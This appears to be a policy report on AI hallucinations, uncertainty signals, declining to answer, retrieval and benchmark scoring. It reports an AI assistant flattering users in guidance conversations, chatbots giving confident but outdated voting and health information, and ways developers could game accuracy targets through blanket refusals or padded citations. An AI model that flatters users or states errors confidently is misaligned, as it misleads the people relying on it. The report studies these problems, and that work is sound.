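People learn to ignore a warning that is usually a false alarm. Suppose a reader checks every flagged claim and each check takes a minute, which is about how much longer people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance* spent on a question when they opened a source. With the detector in the earlier worked example, the reader finds an error roughly every two minutes if one claim in ten is false, but only about every 14 minutes if one in a hundred is. Most people would reasonably stop checking at that point and then miss the few correct flags. A permanent notice that the assistant can make mistakes is even easier to ignore, because it looks the same beside a right answer and a wrong one.

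General warnings may also change people's attitudes without changing what they accept. The 2026 review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment that taught people to be wary of AI as a source. Their general trust in it fell, but false AI content influenced their reasoning as much as before. The review also covers a study of 77 people who worked with a model that inserted plausible misinformation. The users who relied on the model most often copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted a false statement even after hesitating over it.

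There is no direct evidence on how people respond to months of warnings. The experiments by Kim, Villavicencio and their colleagues each took less than half an hour, too short for habits to form. Records of real conversations could cover longer periods, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out that they show what people typed next and little of what they believed or later decided. A developer could test this by showing flags to a random group of users for several months, planting some known errors, and measuring whether the users checked less over time.

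Flags may also change how people read the rest of the answer. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns that a reader who sees a few highlights may assume that the system has checked everything else. An unflagged claim is less likely to be false than a flagged one, but that does not mean it has been verified. The risk is greatest with detectors that compare repeated answers, since they can flag other claims in an answer and leave a common myth unmarked.

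Marks meant to help readers check answers can cause a similar problem. *HoT* (2025) describes a technique that highlights the facts an answer relies on, and acknowledges that the highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers. It proposes having a second model rate each highlight and showing the lower-rated ones more faintly.

The experimental evidence on whether marking some text as uncertain makes unmarked text look safer is indirect and mixed. Villavicencio and colleagues found that word highlights raised agreement with the AI, possibly because the plain text came to look safe, but they didn't test that explanation. In Kim and colleagues' study, people who saw "I'm not sure, but" on half of the answers overcame 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% for people who saw no hedges at all. The figures come from separate statistical models, so the gap is approximate,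 but hedging some answers doesn't seem to have made the others look safer. The study compared whole answers, and readers may treat marked and unmarked claims within one answer differently.

### Declined answers

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to true answers, false answers and refusals. Each of 599 participants rated 18 responses prepared with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One group saw no refusals, two groups saw two refusals, and two groups saw four. In half of the groups with refusals, the AI gave a reason for refusing, such as having found conflicting information.

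On a five-point satisfaction scale, people rated true answers about 0.75 points above false ones, and answers of either kind about 1.9 points above refusals. They also rated false answers 0.82 points lower for accuracy, so they had some idea which answers were false, but they were still more satisfied with those than with refusals.

Giving a reason for refusing helped only when refusals were rare. With two refusals, it raised satisfaction from 1.23 to 1.91. With four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. This is the closest evidence that repetition weakens a message about uncertainty, though it comes from a session of about 17 minutes.

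People also rated the AI's other answers as no more accurate when it sometimes declined to answer. They were right in this experiment, because half of the answers were false in every group. But when a real assistant declines the questions it is least sure of, the answers it does give are more reliable, and users who don't realise this will trust them too little.

Users who need reliable evidence for their work may see refusals differently. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), researchers interviewed people who used AVA, an assistant for policy and development research that declines to answer questions its documents don't cover. Some found "I don't know" useful and took it as a cue to rephrase the question. One said repeated refusals would send them to Google. Another suggested that AVA use loosely related documents to help the user ask a more specific question.

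Searching Google after an AI declines to answer may be a good outcome. Nahar and colleagues did not measure decisions, but Kim and colleagues' experiment allows a rough estimate of how declining would affect them. In a group of 114 people who had no AI, about 93% of answers drew on their own internet searches, compared with 19% among people who had the AI. On the questions the AI answered correctly, 88.5% of decisions were right with the AI and 77.9% without it. On the questions it got wrong, 33.0% were right with it and 64.7% without it.

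Suppose that people whose assistant declines would do as well as the group with no AI. If the assistant's answer has probability $p$ of being right, declining leads to more correct decisions when

$$77.9\,p + 64.7\,(1-p) \;>\; 88.5\,p + 33.0\,(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is below about 75%. An assistant that is 60% sure should therefore decline, since people would be right about 73% of the time on their own and 66% with its answer. An assistant that is 90% sure should answer, because people would then be right about 83% of the time instead of 77%.

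This correctness threshold is only an illustration. The participants were paid to answer every question, whereas somebody at home might give up or guess after a refusal. The calculation also leaves out the time saved by a ready answer, and its result would change if people searched with a second AI system. A better experiment would have the same assistant decline for some people and answer for others, then count correct decisions, abandoned questions and time spent.

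### The preference for a confident answer

People can give higher ratings to formats that mislead them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, adding an explanation to a wrong answer raised people's rating of its justification from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7, close to the 5.52 they gave to explanations of right answers. The share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure, but" helped people make more correct decisions but lowered their wish to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5. "It's not clear, but" did not lower their wish to use the system, though its benefit to their decisions was too small to distinguish from chance.

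These preferences could enter a model through training. Developers commonly ask people which of two responses they prefer, then train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why models write overconfident explanations, since people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. Alternatively, they suggest, a model that has committed to an answer may write whatever text best fits it. Their experiments test neither possibility.

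On the scale of the earlier answering rule, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, Nahar and colleagues' ratings would give a false answer about two thirds of a point instead of a penalty. A model trained only on such ratings would always score higher by answering than by declining, however unlikely its answer was to be right. Real raters may check facts or follow instructions to penalise errors, which would reduce the problem, but ratings from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up clicks, have no such safeguard.

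Nahar and colleagues asked participants how much they disliked uncertainty. Those who disliked it most gave lower overall ratings to an AI that refused to answer, and were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The people who would benefit most from a cautious assistant may therefore be the least willing to use one.

The evidence that such preferences affect product decisions is circumstantial. Yona and colleagues found that most leading models tend not to decline, which is consistent with what users reward but also with how most benchmarks score models. Google's release of Gemini 4 Carbon shows that a developer can sell a model that declines often, at least when invited to in the prompt. Microsoft advises designers of AI products to use first-person hedges, such as "I am 60% confident that", and to test any such wording with real users because it can backfire.

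Some users want more caution from assistants, and share prompts online for making them cite reputable sources and express uncertainty. Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied these prompts in *Epistemic Alignment*. Users pass them on without measuring whether they work. Clark and colleagues also reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, and found no adequate way for users to set such preferences and no tool to confirm that the model had followed them.

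## Do the four measures together deliver most of the benefit?

For published facts, the four measures together probably deliver most of the benefit of reliable stated confidence. They may even help more than reliable confidence would, because retrieval corrects some errors, while a confidence figure can only flag them. The measures deliver much less of the benefit for advice, open-ended explanations and forecasts.

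### The standard of comparison

This section compares the four measures with an assistant whose stated confidence is reliable on every question. Reliable confidence doesn't reduce the number of mistakes, but it lets readers tell where they are likely to be. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them false. It gives 95% confidence to 800 claims, of which 40 are false, and 70% to the other 200, of which 60 are false. A reader who checks only the 200 doubtful claims finds 60 of the 100 errors and knows to expect about one error in twenty among the rest.

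This assistant withholds nothing, so all 900 true claims reach the reader. To match it, the four measures have to remove or mark a similar share of the errors without withholding many correct answers or marking many true claims. An assistant with reliable stated confidence can also search the web, so in the long run developers would want both.

### Which errors each measure reaches

The table rates the measures against seven kinds of error. The ratings are rough judgements.

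| Kind of error | Declining | Retrieval and citations | Claim flags | Tested confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact (an obscure birthday) | Good | Good, if a page has it | Good, because guesses vary | Good within the domain |
| Outdated fact (last year's deadline) | Poor, because the model has no sign of the change | Good, if the page is current | Fair, with a fresh search | Poor until someone grades new cases |
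| Misread source (a death toll the page lacks) | Poor | Adds these errors | Good, if the system checks the cited passage | Good for invoices and forms |
| Widely shared misconception | Poor | Fair | Poor without a search | Fair on average, but rarely picks out the error |
| Faulty reasoning | Fair, mostly in mathematics | Poor | Fair | Fair, where someone can grade the answers |
| Omitted caveat | Poor | Fair | Poor, because no sentence need be false | Poor, unless graders count omissions |
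| Forecast or contested question | Poor, because it withholds useful views | Supplies background | Can mark a judgement as one | Fair for repeated forecasts, none for contested values |

Omitted caveats are the hardest problem for these measures to catch. For example, an answer that NHS patients pay a charge for prescriptions is right for most adults in England but wrong in Scotland. If the assistant describes the English rule accurately and cites an official page, there is no claim to flag, even though the answer leaves out where the rule applies.

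The evidence on misconceptions is mixed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time in January. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard published in August, found that chatbots mostly challenged false stories spread by foreign states and exposed users to fewer of them than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary results. The two tests used different claims, so they don't show that chatbots improved between January and August.

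Search can also introduce false claims. The Decoder describes an earlier NewsGuard test in which six of ten chatbots repeated a fabricated story from the Pravda network of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting those sites directly, it began citing the network's social media posts. But good sources aren't enough. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots had trouble judging claims even though nearly 99% of the sources they cited counted as generally credible.

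### Why the gains do not simply add up

Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors. Retrieval removes 50 of them, and claim flags would catch 60 of the 100 if used alone. If the flags do equally well on the errors that retrieval leaves, they catch 30 of those 50, and 20 reach the reader unmarked. But flags and retrieval may work best on the same errors. If the 60 errors that flags catch include all 50 that retrieval removes, the flags catch only 10 of the remaining 50, and 40 reach the reader unmarked.

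These numbers are illustrative, but the calculation is general. If retrieval removes $R$ errors out of 100, flags alone would catch $F$, and $O$ errors belong to both groups, the number left unmarked is

$$U = 100 - R - F + O$$

With $R = 50$ and $F = 60$, the overlap $O$ could be anywhere from 10 to 50, so $U$ could be anywhere from 0 to 40. Two success rates from separate studies aren't enough to determine $U$ for a real assistant.

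The measures probably overlap a good deal. A flag based on disagreement between repeated answers works best when the model is guessing at an obscure fact, and many such facts are easy to look up. A flag based on a web search may share the faults of the search behind the answer, since an outdated page that misled the assistant can also make the wrong answer pass the check. Checking cited passages should overlap much less, because many of the errors it catches arise only when the assistant retrieves documents. For an assistant that already searches, this check is probably the most useful addition.

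Retrieval also makes the flags less informative. Suppose the 100 errors were among 1,000 claims and the flags wrongly mark 10% of the true claims. Before retrieval, 60 of the 150 flagged claims are errors, or 40%. After retrieval corrects half the errors, 24% of flagged claims are errors if the flags still catch 60% of the remaining errors, and about 10% are if the flags catch only 20%.

Declining can overlap with flags in the same way. If both use the same confidence estimate, the assistant has already declined to give many of the answers that would have been flagged, and the remaining errors are the ones it was confident about. Retrieval and declining combine better because a search often finds the answer to a question the assistant would otherwise decline, which recovers some of the correct answers lost by declining.

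A developer could test how much the measures overlap by having people grade answers to the same questions, produced with each measure alone and with all four together.

### Errors on practical questions

In practice, people encounter many errors that retrieval should prevent. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* presents the first results of a 2026 benchmark run by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They hand-graded answers to 22 questions, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

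Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation about the sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave one answer for the whole UK when the rules differ between its four nations. The chatbots attributed claims to sources inconsistently, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

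The benchmark has only 22 questions, so it is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how common they are. Declining to answer does little about the two clearest faults it reveals, outdated facts and missing caveats. Retrieval can fix outdated facts if the system checks the date of the page. For missing caveats, the assistant would do better to ask which country the user lives in.

Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar mistakes about travel. Copilot told users that they were always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight, leaving out the exceptions. ChatGPT said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, which is true only for people travelling on a visa. An assistant could look up both rules and check its wording against them.

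Voting rules are a demanding test because they differ between states and even counties (States United Democracy Center, *AI and Elections*, 2026) and change with each election. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test of seven AI products before the November midterms. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to the products for 63 close races.

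In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

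Most of these answers already used retrieval. The full collection had 151,872 answers and about 1.57 million citations, an average of ten per answer, so the test largely measures the errors that remain after retrieval. Those errors still look fixable with better use of the same measures. A system could take deadlines only from the state election office's page, confirm that the page covers the current election, and decline to answer if it finds no such page. Because officials publish the right answers, a developer could also grade several hundred past answers and use them to test a confidence score.

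On voting questions, about one answer in three from Claude was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary web version. Whatever explains Claude's error rate, ChatGPT's shows that the technology allows a lower one.

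Caution can also affect some users more than others. When the researchers asked voting questions in Spanish in three states, 32% of the responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. If an assistant kept its error rate low in this way, Spanish speakers would bear much of the burden.

### Errors that no fact-check would find

Other tests suggest that chatbots' answers would still have many faults if their factual errors were corrected. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. If failing on accuracy means containing a factual error, more than half of the answers failed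 only on bias or sources. Bias is harder to verify than a fact such as a deadline, so the 90% figure depends heavily on Forum AI's standards.

The States United Democracy Center found that answers to election questions had become accurate more often but were still incomplete, for example by failing to direct voters to official sources. Counting false statements would not detect such omissions.

Open-ended questions seem especially risky. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five chatbots on health questions. Of 250 answers, about 50 were highly problematic, and 40 of those came from open-ended questions. The article also reports that the chatbots were consistently confident, gave few caveats and refused only two questions. Most of the research on declining to answer uses questions with one short answer, so it covers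 open-ended questions less well.

Many everyday health questions have no settled answer. McNeil (2026), in *Where does AI overstate the evidence on health?*, gives the examples of whether magnesium helps with sleep and whether to take a probiotic after antibiotics. He argues that AI almost never answers that nobody knows. McNeil founded Metafact to help people weigh health evidence, so he has an interest in the matter. But his examples show why a citation isn't enough, since an assistant could accurately cite one small trial of magnesium and still give the reader far too much confidence in it.

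### What people ask

The measures seem best suited to requests for information, which United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts at 24% of ChatGPT messages, up from 14%. Practical guidance makes up about 29%, including tutoring (about 10% of all messages), and writing makes up another 24%. These figures are older, but according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three categories still lead, and asking for information or clarification is still the most common kind of request outside work.

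Practical guidance often includes facts that an assistant can check, such as the dates a tutor gives or the current rules for a tax return. Writing requests, such as one for a polite email, mostly don't need citations. So the measures are relevant to more than a quarter of messages, though they cover many of these only in part.

A smaller share of people ask what to do with their own lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled one million conversations and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. About 6% asked for personal guidance, far below ChatGPT's 29%, partly because the 6% leaves out requests for objective information and general opinions. Health and careers together made up 53% of the guidance conversations.

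Six per cent can still include many serious decisions. The conversations covered medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt. Some users said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so telling them to consult one may leave them without help. Only 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, although others may have had one and not said so.

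All these figures come from the companies' own records. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes a researcher who objects that no independent source can corroborate them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a partial remedy: three outside groups each chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 Claude conversations. Even with full access, researchers would learn how often people ask each kind of question but very little about the harm a wrong answer does.

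### Hedging instead of declining

Yona and colleagues argue that an assistant should give answers it is unsure of and say that it is unsure. If an assistant declines to give 100 answers that each have a 60% chance of being right, it avoids about 40 errors but discards about 60 correct answers. If it hedges instead, the user gets the correct answers along with the errors, all labelled as uncertain. Yona and colleagues compare such an assistant to a good doctor, who earns trust by distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

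They want hedges to faithfully reflect the model's own uncertainty about each answer. "I'm confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm not sure" should mean that it might well give a different one. They consider this easier than recognising errors, because the model's uncertainty can in principle be calculated from the model alone, without checking its answers against the facts.

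The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't always favour hedging. Under the answering rule, an assistant should decline a 60% answer only if an error costs more than 1.5 times what a correct answer is worth. At lower stakes it should answer anyway, ideally with a hedge. Suppose the stakes are higher and an error costs three times as much. Let $a$ be the share of right answers that users accept after seeing the hedge, and $b$ the share of wrong ones. If declining is worth zero, hedging is better when

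$$0.6\,a - 0.4 \times 3\,b > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad a > 2b$$

So users have to accept right answers more than twice as often as wrong ones. A hedge that made them equally wary of both would not be enough at these stakes. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw no hedges ended up agreeing with right answers about 88% of the time and with wrong ones about 67%, a ratio of 1.3. The first-person hedge led to better decisions, so it probably raised the ratio, but it would have to raise it above 2. Hedging is much better suited to users who can check an answer than to users who will act on it at once.

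The argument is also aimed mainly at declining, one of the four measures. A claim flag is a kind of hedge, and Yona and colleagues recommend something very similar for long answers, such as marking a single date or line of code. A developer could decline only the least likely answers, flag the moderately likely ones and leave the rest unmarked. That would keep most of the answers in their example.

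Models would also have to hedge much better than they do now. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that current models usually sound confident even when they are unsure, and Sadi and colleagues found that hedging is only a weak sign of error. So even under a policy of hedging whenever they are uncertain, today's models would still state many errors confidently.

Yona and colleagues point to promising results from prompting, fine-tuning and methods that act on a model's internal activations, but they also describe several obstacles. Developers can teach hedging with fixed examples, but the right hedge changes as training changes the model's knowledge. The training that turns a model into an assistant tends to make it more overconfident. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of its actual uncertainty.

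Even perfectly faithful hedges would miss the errors that a model makes consistently, as flags based on repeated answers do. Yona and colleagues call these errors "honest mistakes" and expect that only better knowledge will fix them. Faithful hedging would score much like those flags in the table, doing best on missing facts.

### Deciding when to search

Yona and colleagues' second argument is that retrieval itself requires self-knowledge. An agent that can't tell what it knows may search for facts it already has, or answer from memory when it should have searched. It also has to weigh a page against its own knowledge when the two conflict. Tests that grade only the final answer can hide this weakness, because a good search engine makes up for poor judgement until the search fails or returns something unexpected.

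A search agent does need some measure of its own uncertainty, but the user doesn't have to see it. A probe that reads the model's activations could trigger a search without the model stating its confidence. For deadlines, prices and other facts that change, a developer can require a search every time. This rule also covers outdated facts, where the model's confidence is a poor guide because the model has no record of the change.

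Yona and colleagues consider fixed rules like this crude, which is a fair criticism in open conversation. A rule based on the type of question will miss some facts that have changed, and needless searches take time and can bring in worse information than the model already had. But the tests by Amani and colleagues suggest that models can already distinguish, to some extent, questions that need a search from those that don't.

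Conflicts between sources are harder to handle with rules. If an article gives a different death toll from the one the model learned in training, the newer figure is usually better, but a satirical or malicious page can also be new. Reliable confidence would help here in a way that the four measures do not. Until models have it, the assistant can show both figures with their dates.

### Advice, judgement and forecasts

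The measures help least with some of the questions that matter most in collective decisions. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that some voters now use AI to choose candidates as well as to research them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal voter in Los Angeles who wanted to keep Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral primary. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race in detail and advised voting for Karen Bass over Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced.

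Even if every fact in that answer had been correct and well cited, the advice would still have been open to dispute, and the result doesn't show whether it was good. A claim flag could at least have marked the recommendation as a judgement.

Questions of judgement probably matter more for collective reasoning than factual ones, for two reasons. First, people can correct a wrong deadline by checking an official page, but there may be nothing to check a poor judgement against. Second, when millions of people consult the same few models, a model's bias pushes all its users in the same direction, whereas the mistakes of many separate advisers would partly cancel out.

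However, shared facts are a large part of reasoning well together. A voter who misses a registration deadline cannot vote, however good the rest of the advice was. Assistants also already appear to help people learn facts. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from conversational AI as from searching for themselves.

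Even reliable stated confidence would not cover everything the four measures miss. For example, whether Bass would be a better mayor than Raman depends partly on what a voter values, and no percentage can express the chance that a value is correct. The ideal assistant has little advantage on such questions over one with the four measures, and both would do best to set out the considerations on each side.

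Personal advice falls in between. In Anthropic's study, Claude was sycophantic (too ready to agree with or praise the user) in 9% of guidance conversations and 25% of those about relationships. It sometimes accepted that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. An assistant with reliable confidence would say that it had heard only one side and couldn't be sure. Retrieval can't supply the other side, and there may be no false statement to flag. But developers can train against this fault directly. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, although other changes between the models may have contributed.

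Reliable stated confidence would add most to forecasts. The question of whether Pratt would reach the top two had a definite answer, but nobody could look it up before the vote. Declining to forecast would have withheld something the voter needed, and a citation could have supported only the background. A tested confidence score works for forecasts that recur often enough for someone to grade them, such as whether a shipment will arrive on time. It can't cover a one-off event in a new situation, where the model's own figure is often the only one available. GPT-5.6's predictions about open conjectures showed that such figures can be useful for ranking possibilities even when they are several times too high.

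## What should outside pressure ask developers to do?

Outsiders should ask developers to publish error and calibration results from tests the developers don't control, and to meet targets on those tests by any method. Demanding the four measures themselves would be simpler, but a developer could adopt all four and implement them badly. Outsiders could instead demand reliable stated confidence, which is the right goal, but there is no accepted test for it in long answers yet.

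### Three demands

| | Adopt the four measures | Make stated confidence reliable | Publish results and meet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders check it? | They can see whether a measure exists, but have to test whether it works | Yes for percentages, not yet for wording in long answers | Yes, if outsiders choose the questions |
| Would developers do it anyway? | Search and citations, mostly. Declining and flags, less so | Slowly | They publish some figures, but choose which |
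| How could a developer game it? | Blanket refusals, padded citations, standard disclaimers | Giving every answer the same confidence | Declining too much, or training on similar questions |
| Effect on reliable stated confidence | Delays it if outsiders treat the measures as enough | Aims at it directly | Speeds it up if the results include calibration |

The case for demanding the four measures is that they are available now and already prevent some errors. Developers adopt some of them without pressure. On 24 November, OpenAI began offering healthcare versions of its models that can search a medical index and return cited findings, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Pressure would matter more for measures that users dislike. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a March update to ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model that reduced "unnecessary dead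 ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing" in response to user feedback. Many of those caveats were probably useless, but the notes give no figures showing whether useful warnings disappeared too.

A developer could add measures that don't work, such as making the assistant refuse whole topics, attach several links to every paragraph, or put the same warning under every answer. The extra links would probably still gain users' trust, since Ding and colleagues found that even random citations raised trust among people who didn't open them.

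Developers can also cite their use of a measure as a legal defence. GALA's *Transparency of Information and Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that when Italy's competition authority investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek over hallucinations, the company argued that it was meeting its duty of diligence partly by using retrieval. But retrieval is weak evidence of diligence unless someone also measures how often the sources support the answers. A rule that named the four measures could also force developers to keep using them after better ones became available.

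Outside pressure might make the most difference to reliable stated confidence, because developers have little commercial reason to pursue it. Users tend to prefer confident answers, and the recent system cards described earlier give no figures for stated confidence in their sections on factual errors. Reliable stated confidence would also help with one-off forecasts, which the four measures barely cover. The training results of Guo and colleagues suggest that developers can achieve it, at least for percentages attached to short answers.

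Outsiders can already test the confidence that models state as percentages, as ConfidenceBench did with 200 private questions. But in its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. A test of percentages therefore measures something that most users never see. Without an accepted test of confidence expressed in ordinary wording, a developer could endorse the goal without setting a date or changing anything in the meantime.

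A poor model can also easily meet a calibration target. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that gets every question wrong and states 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero. Any target for stated confidence therefore also needs a measure of accuracy or discrimination.

Asking developers for results lets them use whatever works, including methods that don't exist yet. The results have to include correct answers as well as errors. Suppose an assistant answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly, and declines 100, but a regulator allows at most 50 errors. The table scores three ways to comply, subtracting three points for each error.

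| Response to the target | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change (misses the target) | 700 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Decline three quarters of its answers at random | 175 | 50 | 775 | 25 |
| Decline mainly the doubtful answers | 600 | 50 | 350 | 450 |

All three responses meet the error limit, but only the last improves the score. To score well at several different penalties, a developer needs a system that can estimate how likely each answer is to be right, which is most of what reliable stated confidence requires. Better search would also raise the score without improving those estimates, so some test runs should have search switched off.

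The main weakness of this demand is that someone has to choose the questions. Short factual questions are the easiest to grade, so a published error rate could improve while advice stayed poor. It also wouldn't count the omitted caveats that Full Fact found. An average can hide worse results for some users, such as the people who asked voting questions in Spanish and got more refusals, errors and blanks. Once a test matters commercially, developers have a reason to train on similar questions.

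### Changing how benchmarks score

Changing benchmarks is probably the quickest way to change developers' incentives, because developers choose between versions of a model partly by benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for answering "I don't know". These nine included GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam.

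The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply that may contain hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a false answer. The survey is more than a year old, and one of the four leaderboards has since stopped updating. Newer tests such as AA-Omniscience penalise errors, but adding a few of them changes little if most scores that developers advertise still reward guessing.

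Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which keeps the existing questions but states the scoring rule in each one. A question might include the rule that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns half a point and an error earns nothing. A model should then answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. This gives the same incentives as taking a point off for each error. When there is no penalty, the question includes an instruction to make a best guess.

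An experiment with four frontier models on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions tested whether a developer would gain or lose by adopting a simple check against hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer, and otherwise it declines to answer.

Each cell in the next table shows the result without the check and then with it. The first two columns come from questions that didn't mention the scoring rule, and the last two come from questions that stated it. The error rates are calculated from the published scores.

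| Model | Right, rule not stated | Wrong, rule not stated | Score, no penalty stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

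The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Opus 4.5. It also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judged on ordinary accuracy would reject it. But it raised every score when the rule was stated.

Declining never raises the score in the "no penalty" column, so the researchers used a different check there, which picks the better of the two answers and never declines. The rise from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro therefore comes from making a second attempt, not from declining. It does show that a cautious developer needn't lose accuracy, because the system can stop declining when a question comes with an instruction to guess.

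The check would also have improved scores under a penalty that the question doesn't mention. With one point off for each error, it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.43 to 0.52 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. A benchmark maker who won't rewrite the questions could therefore still improve incentives by changing only the scoring. Stating the penalty in the question has the further advantage of testing whether a model adjusts to the stakes. GPT-5 without the check scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

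Stating the scoring rule also reversed the accuracy ranking of o4-mini and its more cautious successor, GPT-5-mini. When the question specified that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini almost stopped declining to answer, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had ranked lower because it declined to answer, even though it could answer at least as many questions correctly.

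Even when told the penalty, all four frontier models scored below zero without the check at the high penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when it sees a scoring rule and keep guessing when it doesn't. Benchmarks should therefore report results both with and without the stated rule. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, whose models gain from scoring that rewards declining to answer. But the code is public and the experiment cost less than $2,800, so a university or charity could repeat it on newer models.

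### Testing for more than accuracy

In *Design Sketches* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, proposes a broader set of tests for what it calls epistemic virtue. The tests would be open and have regular leaderboards, written for journalists and others whose opinions influence which systems the public trusts.

Several of the tests address ways of gaming the simpler demands. One scores stated probabilities across many subjects with rules like the Brier score. Another deducts points for hedging that hides what the model is claiming, so a standard disclaimer would earn no points. A third changes only the company or political view in a question to check whether the model favours its own developer or agrees with the user's apparent view.

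The most demanding test is for a "pedantic mode". A program lists every claim a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer, then checks each against sources. The model loses points for any statement that could be read as false. For example, an answer saying NHS patients pay for prescriptions would lose points because a reader could take it to include Scotland, where prescriptions are free. This is one of the few proposals that would catch omitted caveats, which a count of plainly false statements would miss.

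It could also produce answers that few people want to read. If a model loses points for every ambiguous sentence, it scores best by qualifying everything, and Forethought would need its test for clear commitments to counteract that. Pedantic mode is probably more useful as an option for lawyers, journalists and researchers than as the default.

Forethought also suggests changing the methods periodically so that developers can't tune a model to one fixed test. But if the whole test changes, nobody can tell whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test. An auditor could keep part of the test fixed and private, and replace the rest each round. These are proposals from December 2025 without results, so it is still unknown how well the tests would work.

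Any test for excessive caution also needs questions that the model should answer. hamel.dev's *How do we evaluate a model’s ability to express uncertainty* (2025) recommends mixing answerable questions with ones designed to elicit made-up answers. A model that refuses everything would then fail the answerable questions, even though it would do well on the rest.

### Holding developers to their own rules

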